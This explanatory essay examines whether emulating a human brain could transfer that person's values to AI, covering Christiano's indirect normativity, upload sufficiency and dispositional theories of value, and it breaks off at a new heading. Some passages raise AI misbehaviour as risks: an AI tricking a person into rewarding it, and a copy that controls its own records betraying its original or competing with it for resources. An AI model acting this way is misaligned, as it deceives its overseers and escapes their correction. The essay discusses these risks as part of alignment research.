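# Transferring human values by copying a brain instead of stating them

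## The proposal to copy a person instead of writing down what people value

A whole brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces the working of one particular brain closely enough to behave as its owner would. Nobody has built one of a human brain. Neuroscientists would like one to study disease and the mind. Some AI safety researchers are interested because an emulation of a person would presumably have that person's values, without anyone having to write them down. The person whose brain is scanned is the *original*, and the resulting program is the *copy*.

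### The value specification problem

The value specification problem is the difficulty of writing a description of human values that is complete and exact enough for a powerful machine to act on. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates it with an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which resets time repeatedly until events match its owner's description. The owner's mother is inside a burning building, and the owner asks for her to be outside it. The building explodes and throws her out. The owner adds a clause against explosions, and this time the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Both outcomes satisfy the wish as worded. The owner never mentioned that she should be alive and unhurt, because a human rescuer would not need to be told.

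Adding clauses helps only with failures that somebody has already thought of. The values the owner left out were *tacit*, meaning that people hold and use them without having put them into words, and perhaps could not do so if they tried. The 2012 chapter *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* argues more generally that human values are complex and hard to specify. Its argument covers only AI that engineers build from scratch, not AI based on the human mind, such as whole brain emulation.

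### Stating, learning and copying

In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) writes that coding values directly is very difficult and that mistakes could have strong negative consequences. He notes that other researchers have therefore suggested letting an artificial agent learn its values as it develops, much as children do.

*Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group summary of the chapter on value learning in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives an example of how value learning differs from ordinary training by reward. Someone comments "friendly" whenever an AI does something good. An AI built to collect that comment gains by tricking the person into making it. A value learner treats the comment only as evidence about the values it is trying to learn, and tricking the person would make that evidence less reliable. The designers of a value learner must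 still specify what counts as evidence about values and supply a range of candidate values for the AI to choose among. One participant in the discussion asked why anyone should expect that range to include an adequate candidate.

Copying a person starts with a brain that already has the values. A team scans the brain, builds a model from the scan and runs the model on a computer. *Building Brains on a Computer*, a January 2026 essay from Asimov Press, divides the work into recording the brain's activity, reconstructing its wiring and using both to model the brain digitally. The essay also distinguishes emulation from language models, which can finish a sentence as a person would but use a different architecture from the brain's, much as an airliner flies without flapping its wings. Training a chatbot on human writing therefore counts as learning from examples, even if the chatbot sounds human.

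Copying a person still requires a specification, but of the brain rather than of ethics. *Replication Ethics* (2017) points out that emulation depends on knowing which features and processes of the brain matter to its function. Nobody knows whether a description in terms of neurons and synapses would be enough. Supporters can reply that experiments might at least settle this question, but no similar experiment will produce the full list of clauses for the Outcome Pump.

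### The argument for copying

The case for the proposal comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person's values are dispositions of his or her nervous system. A disposition is a standing tendency to respond in a certain way if certain circumstances arise, whether or not they ever do.
2. A good enough copy of that nervous system has the same dispositions.
3. So the copy has the person's values, although nobody stated them.

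Before the accident, the owner of the Outcome Pump had never considered rescues through a second-storey window, and so had no opinion about them to write down. But the owner already had a tendency to be horrified by one. If that tendency is a fact about the owner's brain, then a program that reproduces the brain's working has it too, and would reject the window without anyone having written a rule about windows.

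The main difficulty is deciding when a copy is "good enough", which depends on the circumstances in which it will have to act. A copy could match its original through an afternoon's conversation but diverge under stress, after a year, or once it held power that no human has held.

Two well-known puzzles about emulation matter less here. *Replication Ethics* notes that a working emulation would not necessarily be conscious, and that even a conscious one would not necessarily be the same person as the original. The argument can do without both, provided that values really are dispositions, since a program can share someone's dispositions without being that someone. (A reader who thinks that valuing something requires feeling something will reject premise 1, and for that reader consciousness matters a great deal.)

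Nor does the conclusion include any promise that the values are good ones. The copy gets whatever the original had.

### Who has made it, and how confidently

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* treats the idea as a form of "augmentation", which means starting with a creature whose motives are already desirable and making it more intelligent, instead of designing good motives from scratch. Brain emulations are an example because they are likely to have human desires. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a survey of what neuroscience could contribute to the field, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) object that a straightforward replica of a human brain would reproduce human weaknesses along with the strengths. Humans make war, favour their own group and fall for manipulation. Copying an exemplary person such as Gandhi would not solve the problem, in their view, because the choice raises hard questions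 about identity and values, and the replica may behave in unintended ways if it gets physical details wrong or receives different inputs. They recommend identifying particular beneficial properties of the brain, such as the capacity for cooperation, and reproducing only those.

That recommendation gives up the main attraction of copying, because anyone who picks out the good properties has to know which ones they are, and that means specifying values at least in part.

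According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Eth (2017) suggested that whole brain emulation is likely the best path to safe artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with abilities as broad as a human being's), especially if the brains belong to particularly moral people. The review also warns, in a point that bears directly on premise 2, that an emulated brain may turn out less moral than the physical one because its environment and abilities will be so different. It describes machines that only take inspiration from the brain's architecture as potentially even less safe, since they may lack the safeguards of an exact copy. On this view, a partial copy may be worse than a whole one, which is the opposite of what Mineault and colleagues recommend. The disagreement is about whether anyone can tell in advance which parts of a brain keep a person moral.

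*Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) states the argument with the fewest qualifications. It claims that the emulation will begin as an exact replica of the original's personality, including memories, traits and "internal value system". It also claims that emulation will inevitably lead to superintelligence, and concludes that the first person to copy should be chosen with great care. In the excerpt, premise 2 is part of the definition of "emulation". This makes the premise true, but leaves open whether any real program would meet the definition.

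The fullest recent statement comes from a 2025 post, *Alignment as uploading with more steps*. Its author offers emulation as an "existence proof" for alignment, meaning agreement between what a machine pursues and what the person it serves wants. Scan someone's brain, run the copy faster than the original thinks, and the result is a more capable agent that is still very nearly on the original's side. The author then separates two claims of different strength:

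- *Weak upload sufficiency*: a typical emulation cares "at least a little bit" about its original. If such a copy came to run the world, it would protect the original from harm.
- *Strong upload sufficiency*: near-perfect alignment between original and copy is possible, even to the point where the copy serves the desires the original had before the scan and gives no special weight to its own welfare.

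The author is confident of the weak claim, but allows that a badly run scheme could break it, for example by running the copy ten thousand times faster than everything around it until it went insane. The author believes only that the strong claim holds approximately, for some people and not for others. The evidence for both claims is largely introspective. The author says they would not exploit a copy and would not expect, as a copy, to scheme against the original. One person's expectations give little reason to generalize to a "typical" emulation.

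Upload sufficiency also goes further than the numbered argument. Suppose someone wants above all to stay alive. A faithful copy has the same wish, but its "I" refers to the copy, so the two may end up competing for the same computer or house even though their values match exactly. Philosophers call such values indexical because they refer to whoever holds them. The post acknowledges this difficulty and gives a milder example, which is wanting to solve mathematical problems oneself for the next ten thousand years rather than wanting somebody to solve them. Re-centring highly indexical values on the copy can fail, so copying may reproduce a person's values perfectly and still leave the original without an ally.

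Another worry is that a copy made once would tend to drift away from its original's state of mind over time. The author thinks the copy would have to keep studying the original to keep understanding her goals, and suspects that, under most conditions, strong upload sufficiency eventually decays into weak upload sufficiency or something worse. The original changes too. At seventy, she may have moved further from her earlier values than the copy has, and the argument does not settle which of the two should then count as the authority.

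The post then suggests that learning a person's values may require copying the person. Its author proposes a hypothesis called *weak upload necessity*, which holds that it is very hard in practice to build a smarter agent aligned with a person unless the agent contains an emulation of that person, explicitly or implicitly. A system that learned someone's preferences by observation would need an ever more detailed model of that person, until the model amounted to a copy. The author gives no proof and says they know of no airtight mathematical argument for or against the hypothesis.

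The essayist at Asimov Press began researching emulation with much the same hope, that imparting human thought and behaviour directly to AI models might bring them closer to human values. By January 2026 the essayist was "less certain about this assumption", citing the speed of AI development. This objection is about timing, since the essayist expects the first human emulation within decades, not years, and it does not dispute either premise. The essayist now bases more of the case for emulation on its scientific and medical uses.

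### A copy that acts and a copy that defines

All these proposals, with the partial exception of Mineault and colleagues' selective one, treat the copy as an agent that someone switches on to make decisions. A copy could instead serve as a definition, with a different system pursuing a goal that refers to what the copied person would conclude under certain conditions. Nobody would need to run the copy, just as a will can direct an executor to do "what my sister would have thought fair" without the sister being present.

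Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, worked out the second use in his post *A formalization of indirect normativity* (21 April 2012). "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's term for specifying a way to find out what to value, rather than specifying the values themselves.

Christiano's construction starts with one person and a large amount of high-resolution data about that person's brain. *H* is the simplest mathematical system that would match the data. An exhaustive search through possible models would find *H*. The search would be impossible to run, but this does not matter because it is only part of a definition. *T* is an idealized computer with no limits on time or memory. Christiano told readers of *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, the page where he announced the post, that *T* could be a Turing machine with an input tape or a version of Python with unlimited memory.

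The definition then puts *H* in front of *T*. *H* can build itself a pleasant place to work, create colleagues by copying itself or other people, and think for as long as the problem takes. Eventually the process returns a number, *U*, and the AI's only goal is to maximize *U*.

Christiano meant *U* to be a computation that takes no inputs and returns a single number, though at least one reader took it to be a function that scores descriptions of the universe. The AI's behaviour can affect this number even though it isn't an input, because the people inside the hypothetical may simulate the AI and base the number they return on what it does. They could use this to steer the AI in detail, for instance by rewarding it for replacing itself with a different kind of agent.

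The AI cannot calculate *U* and does not have to. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares the definition of *U* to "the number of primes less than $2^{2^{100}}$", which is easy to define but far harder to compute. A mathematician can still draw sensible conclusions about that number. Christiano hoped that an AI that reasons as well as people do could likewise work out that torturing human beings would probably lower *U*, since people can already tell that it would.

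He claimed that, to his knowledge, the design was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restriction. He did not think it was an adequate solution to controlling AI, and he wrote that nobody would want to run an AI with these values. But he also wrote that a precise definition lets critics state their objections precisely, which they did.

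One reader of *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* proposed replacing the brain data in the definition with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the data, and an instruction to search for the data that produced it. The new definition picks out the same *H* and the same *U*, but an AI that could not break the hash would learn nothing from the definition about torture or anything else. The objection is strong because the proposal conflates specifying someone's values exactly with giving a machine usable knowledge of them. As a fallback, Christiano suggested that the AI could use the models people have of one another, or ask people questions. The reader doubted that the AI could frame the questions before it had a workable model of a human being.

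Another reader pointed out that a person shut in a box for life to answer a moral question might grow resentful or ill, and answer out of spite. Christiano replied that unlimited computing power would let *H* arrange comfortable surroundings and company, but he conceded that *H*'s values might shift in other ways. *H* would soon realize that it was living in a hypothetical, and he thought that if he were in *H*'s position, his own views about the moral importance of hypothetical people would change. This drift happens inside the definition, before *H* gives its first answer, whereas an acting copy would drift over years in the world. If people's values turn out to be largely selfish, as a further comment suggested, *H* and its colleagues might direct the AI to look after them instead of the biological humans who started it.

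*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that the proposal leaves simulated people to work out what humans value. It suggests instead using neuroscience to identify the human decision procedure, idealizing it by its own standards and giving the result to an AI. This would produce something that outsiders could examine, which *H* does not, but it also requires the explicit account of human values that copying was meant to avoid.

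*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* doubts that copying a brain avoids the need to state what people value. Any feasible model of a brain will simplify it, and each simplification is a decision about what matters to moral judgement. For example, a modeller might leave out hunger because it makes people less charitable and clouds their thinking. But people sympathise with the hungry partly because they can suffer from hunger themselves, which is a reason to keep it. Choosing whether to include hunger is therefore an ethical decision, even though it looks like one about physiology.

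## What values are if they are dispositions of a nervous system

The argument for copying starts from the premise that a person's values are dispositions of their nervous system. Philosophers disagree about what it is to value something, and the premise is easier to defend on some of their accounts than on others.

Nora keeps her promises. Years ago her friend Tom gave her the only manuscript of a novel he had abandoned, and she promised never to let anyone publish it. Tom is now dead. Nora's promise-keeping involves several separate tendencies:

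- She does what she promised when the time comes, even at some cost to herself.
- She hesitates before promising anything she may be unable to do.
- She notices when a new plan conflicts with an old promise, and changes the plan.
- She feels uneasy when she is tempted to break her word, and ashamed if she does break it.
- She trusts people less once they have broken theirs.
- When a promise becomes pointless she asks the other person to release her. Tom can't, so she treats her promise to him as still binding.
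- She would say, if somebody asked, that promises matter.
- She wants to go on being someone who keeps her word, and would turn down a pill that made her stop caring.

### Tendencies that may never show

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), no actual behaviour ever seems necessary for an object to have its dispositions. Likewise, Nora is disposed to refuse any publisher who asks for Tom's novel, even if none ever does.

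On the simplest definition, a thing is disposed to give response *r* to stimulus *s* if and only if it would give *r* if it underwent *s*. A fragile glass would break if someone struck it, and Nora would refuse if someone asked. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, prefers to think of a disposition as a generalization about what would happen across a range of normal conditions. If Nora said yes to a publisher while delirious with fever, she would still have the disposition to refuse, because a fever is not a normal condition.

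Like the owner of the Outcome Pump, Nora has dispositions for situations she has never considered. Schwitzgebel points out that someone who believes there are eight planets seems also to believe there are fewer than nine. It is less clear whether that person believes there are fewer than 127, and Schwitzgebel doubts that the brain stores each such belief separately. Similarly, Nora would probably refuse a film producer, or a student who wanted to put one chapter online, without having stored a rule about producers or students. In some cases there may be no settled answer. She might refuse the student on a Monday but give in on a Friday when she was tired, so an exact description of her dispositions has to use probabilities.

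### The policy that an exact copy shares

A *policy*, written π, collects all of a person's dispositions to act into a single rule. Let a *history* be a finite sequence of experiences,

$$h = (o_1, o_2, \ldots, o_n),$$

where each experience includes the person's awareness of what she has just done. Let $H$ be the set of all possible histories, $A$ the set of possible actions, and $\Delta(A)$ the set of ways to spread probability over those actions. A policy is then a function

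$$\pi : H \to \Delta(A),$$

and $\pi(a \mid h)$ is the probability that the person does $a$ after history $h$. If $h$ ends with a publisher's letter, $\pi(\text{refuse} \mid h)$ might be 0.98. The function has a value for every history in $H$, including the enormous majority that will never happen.

An exact functional copy of Nora has the same policy as Nora at the moment of copying, because it starts in the same brain state and follows the same two rules. Her brain is in state $s_0$ when the team scans it. The first rule, $u$, gives her next brain state from her present state and her next experience, so $s_t = u(s_{t-1}, o_t)$. The second, $g$, gives the probability $g(a \mid s_t)$ of each action in each state. After a history $h$ of $n$ experiences, her policy is therefore $\pi(a \mid h) = g(a \mid s_n)$.

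The copy has its own states and its own two rules, $u'$ and $g'$. It is an exact functional copy if some translation φ from brain states to program states meets three conditions. The program starts in the state $\varphi(s_0)$, and for every state $s$, experience $o$ and action $a$,

$$u'(\varphi(s), o) = \varphi(u(s, o)) \quad \text{and} \quad g'(a \mid \varphi(s)) = g(a \mid s).$$

Give both of them the experience $o_1$. Nora's brain moves to $s_1$, and the program moves to $u'(\varphi(s_0), o_1)$, which equals $\varphi(s_1)$. The same step works for $o_2$ and for every later experience, so after any history $h$ the program is in state $\varphi(s_n)$. It therefore does $a$ with probability $g'(a \mid \varphi(s_n)) = g(a \mid s_n)$, exactly as Nora would. (If chance affects how a brain changes, $u$ gives probabilities for the next state, and the argument goes through with those.)

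The definition does most of the work here, and a real emulation would satisfy its conditions only approximately, for some states and some experiences.

Nora and her copy share a policy, but they can act differently after the scan because their histories then differ. Nora goes home, while the copy learns that it is running on a computer. Copying also transfers Nora's tendencies to revise her values, such as a readiness to change her mind after a good argument, because these are part of $s_0$, $u$ and $g$.

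David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, holds that if two things are exactly alike internally and obey the same laws of nature, they have the same dispositions. A perfect physical duplicate of Nora's brain would therefore have the same dispositions as the original. This principle does not cover an emulation on computer chips, which is physically very different from a brain. But Lewis also notes that different fragile things can be fragile because of different internal properties, which he calls "causal bases". Similarly, neurons could be the causal basis of Nora's tendency to refuse publishers, and chips running a program could be the causal basis of the copy's.

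Some philosophers identify a disposition with its causal basis. On this view, Nora and the copy strictly have two different dispositions that lead to the same behaviour. Lewis says that if he had to choose, he would instead identify the disposition with the property of having some suitable basis or other, which Nora and the copy can share. Which view is right makes no difference to how Nora or the copy behaves.

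A more serious limit on what a policy can establish is that something could have Nora's policy without being a functional copy of her, although any exact functional copy would have it. An impossibly large table listing her response to every history would have the same policy, but nothing inside it would resemble noticing, planning or wanting. Whether the table would value keeping promises depends on what valuing is.

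### Valuing as a pattern of action, feeling and thought

Schwitzgebel's account is the most favourable to copying. He argues that to have an attitude is mainly to match, closely enough, the pattern of dispositions that ordinary people regard as characteristic of it. Someone who values her marriage will probably say so, spend time working through its tensions without resenting the effort, accept some setbacks in her career, and feel alarm if her spouse seems to be changing his mind about her. In a later post, *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (2024), Schwitzgebel sorts these dispositions into behaviour, conscious feeling and thought. On this account, her value is the whole set of tendencies, and no single tendency is the real value behind the others.

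Schwitzgebel tests the idea on imaginary aliens from Beta Hydri. They trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, enjoy getting it, and daydream about the praise they will receive when they bring it home. He thinks ordinary people who knew nothing about the aliens' biology would still say they value molybdenum over gold. He would stand by that description even if the aliens turned out to be solid balsa wood. To him, how a mind is built matters only insofar as it supports the pattern. By the same reasoning, a software copy that matches Nora's pattern values keeping promises, because "valuing" means matching the pattern.

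The huge table fails this test, since it has no thoughts to match Nora's. An exact functional copy does much better, because its internal states change as hers do. But the pattern includes feelings, and a working emulation might not be conscious. Schwitzgebel's general answer for partial matches is "kind of", as with Alfred, a manager who is grateful to an old benefactor in some moods and resents him in others. A copy that acted and reasoned like Nora but felt nothing would presumably be another partial match.

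Copying also has an advantage over written statements when a person's dispositions only partly match a stated value. Suppose Nora is scrupulous about promises to friends but neglects promises to colleagues. Anyone writing down her values would have to choose between "promises matter" and a long list of exceptions, which she might not recognize. A copy of her brain would inherit the uneven pattern as it is.

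Some attitudes require more than the right dispositions. Nobody can know something false, for example. Schwitzgebel suggests that perhaps nobody can have marital love for Benjy unless Benjy is alive, because a widow can be disposed only to *try* to make plans with him. Keeping a promise seems to have a similar condition, since only a person who made a promise can keep it. Tom died before the copy existed. The copy will remember promising him and will be disposed to do whatever it thinks the promise requires, but whether it is keeping a promise depends on whether it counts as the person who made one. This hardly matters for Tom's wishes, because the novel stays unpublished either way.

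Many scholars agree that valuing something entails having various dispositions, as Jahn and Beck (2023) observe in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*. Schwitzgebel makes the stronger claim that valuing something is nothing more than having those dispositions. Moore and Botterill (2023) reject his account of belief in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, and other critics argue that stored representations in the mind explain psychological findings that dispositions cannot. If something similar is true of valuing, then Nora's pattern of behaviour, feeling and thought is a symptom of her value, and an engineer would have to show that the copy has the underlying representation as well as the pattern.

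Schwitzgebel allows that people have some choice about how to talk about attitudes. He recommends his own usage because people care about the broad pattern of dispositions when they praise, blame and predict one another. So values transfer by definition only for those who adopt his definition, and adopting it does not make the engineering easier, because the scan still has to capture whatever supports the pattern.

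### Wanting to want

Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (1989, reprinted 1999) deals with what it is for a person to value something and what makes a thing valuable, two questions that are easy to confuse.

Lewis holds that to value something is to desire to desire it. Suppose a publisher offers Nora a large sum one evening, and she finds that she hardly cares about Tom's wishes any more. This dismays her, and she wishes she cared as she used to. On Lewis's account, she still values keeping her promise because she still wants to want to keep it. Her ordinary desire to keep the novel private can fade while that value remains.

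Lewis says, roughly, that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. What people value now may differ from what they would value under those conditions. If Nora valued revenge, an exact copy of her would value it too, even though revenge might fail Lewis's test.

An exact functional copy of Nora desires to desire what she does if a desire is any state with the right causes and effects, which is how Lewis thought of mental states generally. The copy's states have the same causes and effects as hers, including those that play the role of desires about desires. A philosopher who thinks that a desire must also involve felt longing, or living tissue, will say that the copy needs more than these states to have desires, and that this further claim needs its own evidence.

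The copy would also come to value whatever Nora would under ideal conditions, if those conditions can be described as a history of experience. It therefore carries some information about what is valuable in Lewis's sense, as well as about what Nora values today. To extract that information, someone would have to know which conditions are ideal and then put the copy through them. Christiano's proposal for indirect normativity depends on much the same hope.

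Harry Frankfurt's theory also involves desires about desires, but he used them to explain which desires are a person's own. In *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own* (2014), Sayre-McCord and Smith describe his account as the most influential one, and add that some philosophers use accounts of this kind to explain valuing. According to Frankfurt, a person identifies with a desire when she wants it to be the one that moves her to act. An addict may crave a drug but want not to act on the craving. Nora would like the publisher's money, but she is also loyal to Tom and wants that loyalty to decide what she does. Philosophers who use Frankfurt's account to explain valuing would count her loyalty as her value and her wish for money as only something that happens in her.

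An exact copy of Nora has both of her desires and endorses the same one. Some philosophers, however, hold that a desire is a person's own only if it arose in the right way. They could object that Nora grew loyal to Tom over years of friendship, while engineers installed the copy's loyalty in an afternoon. A supporter of copying can reply that the loyalty still came from the friendship, through Nora's brain. Neither side disputes what the copy would do with the manuscript.

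On both Lewis's and Frankfurt's accounts, copying a person's brain transfers her values along with the desires she would rather not have. This matters if the copy is inexact. Suppose a scan captures Nora's endorsement of her loyalty perfectly but makes money slightly more appealing to her copy. The copy would still value its promise to Tom but would break it for money. Checking only whether the copy had Nora's values would not reveal the error.

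### Quantities and learned influences in the brain

Neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make choices, offers a more mechanical account. In a common version, the brain computes how much each option is worth on a single scale, compares the results and chooses the option worth the most. Experimenters have recorded neurons whose activity tracks such quantities. When the publisher's letter arrives, Nora's brain would assign one quantity to refusing and another to accepting. Her value is then either that quantity or whatever stored state her brain computes it from.

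A related theory in philosophy identifies desires with states of the brain's reward system, which learns from good and bad outcomes. According to Pober's *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (2024), Arpaly and Schroeder's original version holds that an organism desires something if its reward system treats that thing as a reward on receiving it. In Pober's revision, the organism desires something if its reward system expects that thing to be rewarding. The revision seems to fit Nora's case more easily, because she wants Tom's novel to stay unpublished forever and there is no moment at which she will receive that.

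A hard choice may involve more than one psychological component. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, separates the urge to act from valence, which is how good or bad a prospect seems. He argues that valence enters directly into decisions, while the urge affects them only indirectly, when suppressing it takes effort and feels unpleasant. If he is right, a copy of Nora would need to find breaking her promise as bad as she does. It would also need to find resisting the publisher's money as tiring as she does, or the two would decide differently at the end of a long day.

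These quantities are not measures of how good the outcomes are. *What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan, 2021) examines a tension in Lewis's ethics. Lewis held that a rational person maximizes expected value, but also that morality is largely about things like honour, loyalty and affection, so a good person sometimes should not bring about the best outcome. Nolan finds this combination strange but consistent, as long as what a good and rational person maximizes is not moral value. Suppose publishing the novel would delight thousands of readers and pay for an operation that Tom's nephew needs. Nora might still refuse out of loyalty. Her brain may assign the higher number to refusing, but that number reflects her relation to Tom as well as the state of the world afterwards.

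If values are quantities in a reward system, matching a person's dispositions is no longer enough to transfer their values. The huge table has Nora's policy but computes no quantities, so on this account it has none of her values. There would be a much stronger case that an emulation that modelled her reward system in detail had them. But that case would depend on showing that the scan recorded the relevant states and that a simulated reward system counts as a reward system.

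*Shard theory*, which AI alignment researchers proposed in 2022, describes values as many separate learned influences on decisions. Each influence, or "shard", forms when rewards reinforce certain computations in certain situations, and it becomes active in similar situations later. Nora might have one shard from childhood, when her parents praised her for keeping her word, and another from the time a friend let her down. A third might come from her affection for Tom and become active whenever she sees his handwriting. A shard theorist would describe what Schwitzgebel would call one value as several influences that usually favor the same decision.

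Here too, whether the values transfer is a factual question, because it depends on whether the copy contains the learned computations. Even a perfect copy might behave differently from the original if it met different cues. If it never saw handwriting again, the shard connected with Tom would seldom be active, and ambition might determine more of its decisions, though no shard had changed since the scan. Shard theory is still a conjecture about how people learn, with much less experimental support than the neuroeconomic account.

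Nobody can yet say which of these mechanical accounts is closest to the truth. In *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), Sarma, Hay and Safron called for systematic replication of the key findings about the neuropsychology of human values. They noted that several sciences had found low rates of replication, and that researchers still disagreed about whether emotions come mainly from evolved programs or from social inference. This uncertainty is a serious problem for anyone who wants to build human values from a theory of the brain, but less so for someone who copies the whole brain in enough detail, since the copy will contain whatever people actually have, whether reward states, shards or both. However, an engineer who leaves things out of the copy to save memory needs to know which theory is right.

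### Dispositions that circumstances hide

A fragile glass packed in foam will not break when someone drops the box, but most people would say that the glass is still fragile. Philosophers call this *masking*. The foam blocks the process by which a blow normally breaks the glass, without changing the glass itself.

A copy of Nora might hold her promise to Tom in the same way. If it ran on a server, had no access to the manuscript and never heard from a publisher, it would be disposed to protect the novel for as long as it ran but would never do anything that showed it. In *Why I Evince No Worry about Super-Spartans* (2017), Schwitzgebel discusses the similar case of Super-Spartans, imaginary people who suffer pain without ever showing it. He argues that dispositions to have certain thoughts and experiences can still operate inwardly when an opposing force blocks their outward expression, though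 he accepts a dispositional account only of belief and other attitudes, not of pain. The copy could likewise keep thinking about Tom's wishes without anyone outside seeing a sign of it.

Some philosophers deny that masked dispositions are really there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Choi and Gundersen the view that a packed glass is disposed to break when struck *without the packing*, but not disposed to break when struck. Critics object that an identical glass outside the box is disposed to break when struck, and it seems odd that foam could change the glass itself. Lewis suspects that the two sides may differ only in how they describe the same facts. Someone can say that an antidote masks a poison's power to kill, or that the poison is disposed to kill anyone who swallows it without the antidote. Both sides agree about what would happen to the glass if someone removed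 the foam. Likewise, before giving a copy new powers, people need to know what it would do without the things that now restrain it.

Ordinary life can also mask a person's worse dispositions. Suppose Nora would sell the novel if she were certain nobody would ever find out. As a human, she can never be certain of this, so she never sells it and thinks she is completely loyal. A copy with control over its own records might become certain. It would then betray Tom because a perfectly accurate scan had copied a tendency Nora had all along.

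Some of Nora's reliability may not be a disposition of hers. Lewis describes Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to bother because he has a very big brother. The disposition that protects Willie belongs to his brother. Similarly, Nora may keep her appointments because her husband reminds her of them every morning. If so, a team that scanned only Nora would get a copy that forgot its appointments, however good the scanner was.

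Other dispositions disappear when they are tested. Lewis, following C. B. Martin, calls these *finkish*. One of Martin's examples is a live wire connected to a device that cuts off the current as soon as a conductor touches the wire. The device removes the disposition itself, unlike foam around a glass, which leaves the glass fragile.

Nora's loyalty to Tom could be finkish in one respect. It may depend on her belief that she is the person who made him the promise, in which case convincing evidence that she was only a copy would weaken or end it. Her policy already includes this weakness, because some histories in $H$ contain such evidence, and an exact copy has it too. The copy may well come across such evidence in its first hour, though Nora probably never will.

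## Evidence that people hold values they cannot state

Nora could not say in advance whether her loyalty to Tom would survive the news that she was only a copy, so nobody could find out by asking her. Psychologists have documented more ordinary gaps between what people say about their values and what they are disposed to judge or do. The gaps are of four kinds:

- Nora leaves a value *unstated* if she could put it into words but hasn't. She has never said that she would turn down a film producer, but she would say so if someone asked.
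- A value is *unstatable* for her if she reliably sorts cases by it and still can't say, when asked, what she is going by.
- She *misreports* a value if she describes it wrongly, however sincerely.
- She *fails to act on* a value if she describes it correctly and then does something else.

A team that wanted to write down Nora's values could learn the ones she hadn't mentioned by interviewing her for longer, and better questions might catch her misreports. Where she fails to act on a value, she might prefer a machine that followed what she said. Interviewing fails completely only for values she cannot state, so the argument for copying most needs evidence of those.

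### Principles that people follow but cannot name

In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) first established which principles people's judgements followed, then asked the same people to explain those judgements. Volunteers on a website read short stories about life-and-death choices and rated each choice from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). The stories formed 18 pairs, and the stories in each pair differed in only one respect.

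In one story, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar, so that the man's body slows it and saves five people. In another, Frank gets the same result by pushing the man with his hands. In a third, Jeff doesn't pull a lever that would have stopped the man from falling. In a fourth, Dennis pulls a lever to divert the boxcar onto a side track and save the five, but as a side effect the lever drops a man in front of the boxcar there. Comparing Evan with Frank isolates the effect of physical contact, comparing him with Jeff isolates action versus omission, and comparing him with Dennis isolates harm as a means versus harm as a side effect.

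All three factors affected the ratings of the 332 people in the analysis. On average, they rated Evan's conduct 0.70 points less permissible than Jeff's and 0.50 points less permissible than Dennis's, and they rated Frank's 1.07 points less permissible than Evan's. The expected difference was statistically significant in 17 of the 18 pairs.

The researchers then showed participants pairs of stories they had rated in line with one of the principles, reminded them which story they had judged more permissible, and asked why. An explanation counted as sufficient if it named any factual difference between the stories that could account for the ratings, even one the researchers had not thought of. The percentages below are shares of the 526 usable explanations, not of people, and one explanation could fall under several headings.

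| What the explanation did | Action worse than omission | Intended harm worse than side effect | Contact worse than no contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a sufficient reason | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Gave a reason that did not fit the ratings | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| Expressed uncertainty about how to justify them | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Denied any moral difference | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Blamed a slip, or assumed facts not in the story | 10% | 29% | 32% |

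Most people could state the principle about actions when asked, so at most they had not put it into words before. The principle about intended harm is the best evidence in this literature for a value people cannot state. People's ratings followed it, but two-thirds of their explanations contained no adequate reason, even when both stories were side by side on the screen.

Some of these people may have had nothing to explain. The average differences were small in many pairs, and the ratings varied a good deal, so some people must have matched the principle by accident, for example through a slip of the mouse. Cushman and colleagues reasoned that if slips were the cause, people should have blamed them equally often for all three principles. Instead, people blamed a slip or invented facts after 9 per cent of the judgements on intended harm and contact, and after 5 per cent of those on action.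 The gap between the principles also remained after the researchers allowed for the size of the rating difference in each pair. Accidents therefore probably account for some of the failures, but not for the contrast with the principle about actions.

The pattern also seems to be widespread. For *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007), Hauser, Cushman and colleagues collected many responses to similar dilemmas over the web. The judgements fitted the principle about intended harm and varied little by gender, age, education, ethnicity or religion.

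The researchers stated the principle in one sentence, which is a difficulty for the argument for copying. Philosophers have long discussed it as the doctrine of double effect. Many of the people who followed the principle could not state it, but an outsider with well-chosen pairs of stories could write it down without copying anyone's brain. Because the principle varies so little from group to group, one statement might serve for many people. However, the method finds only what somebody already suspects. The researchers built their pairs around three factors chosen beforehand, and nobody knows how many others they would have to try before they had a complete account of one person's values.

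It is also unclear whether every principle that shapes people's judgements is one of their values. People often identified the contact principle and then refused to defend it. One participant supposed that pulling a line had seemed more passive than pushing a man, but added that "that view is hard to justify now". If valuing something means wanting to want it, as Lewis thought, this person has a disposition against touching victims but does not value it. Similar doubts may apply to the other two principles, because Cushman and Young (2011) present evidence that both come from the way people represent events in general, not only moral ones.

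### Judgements without reasons

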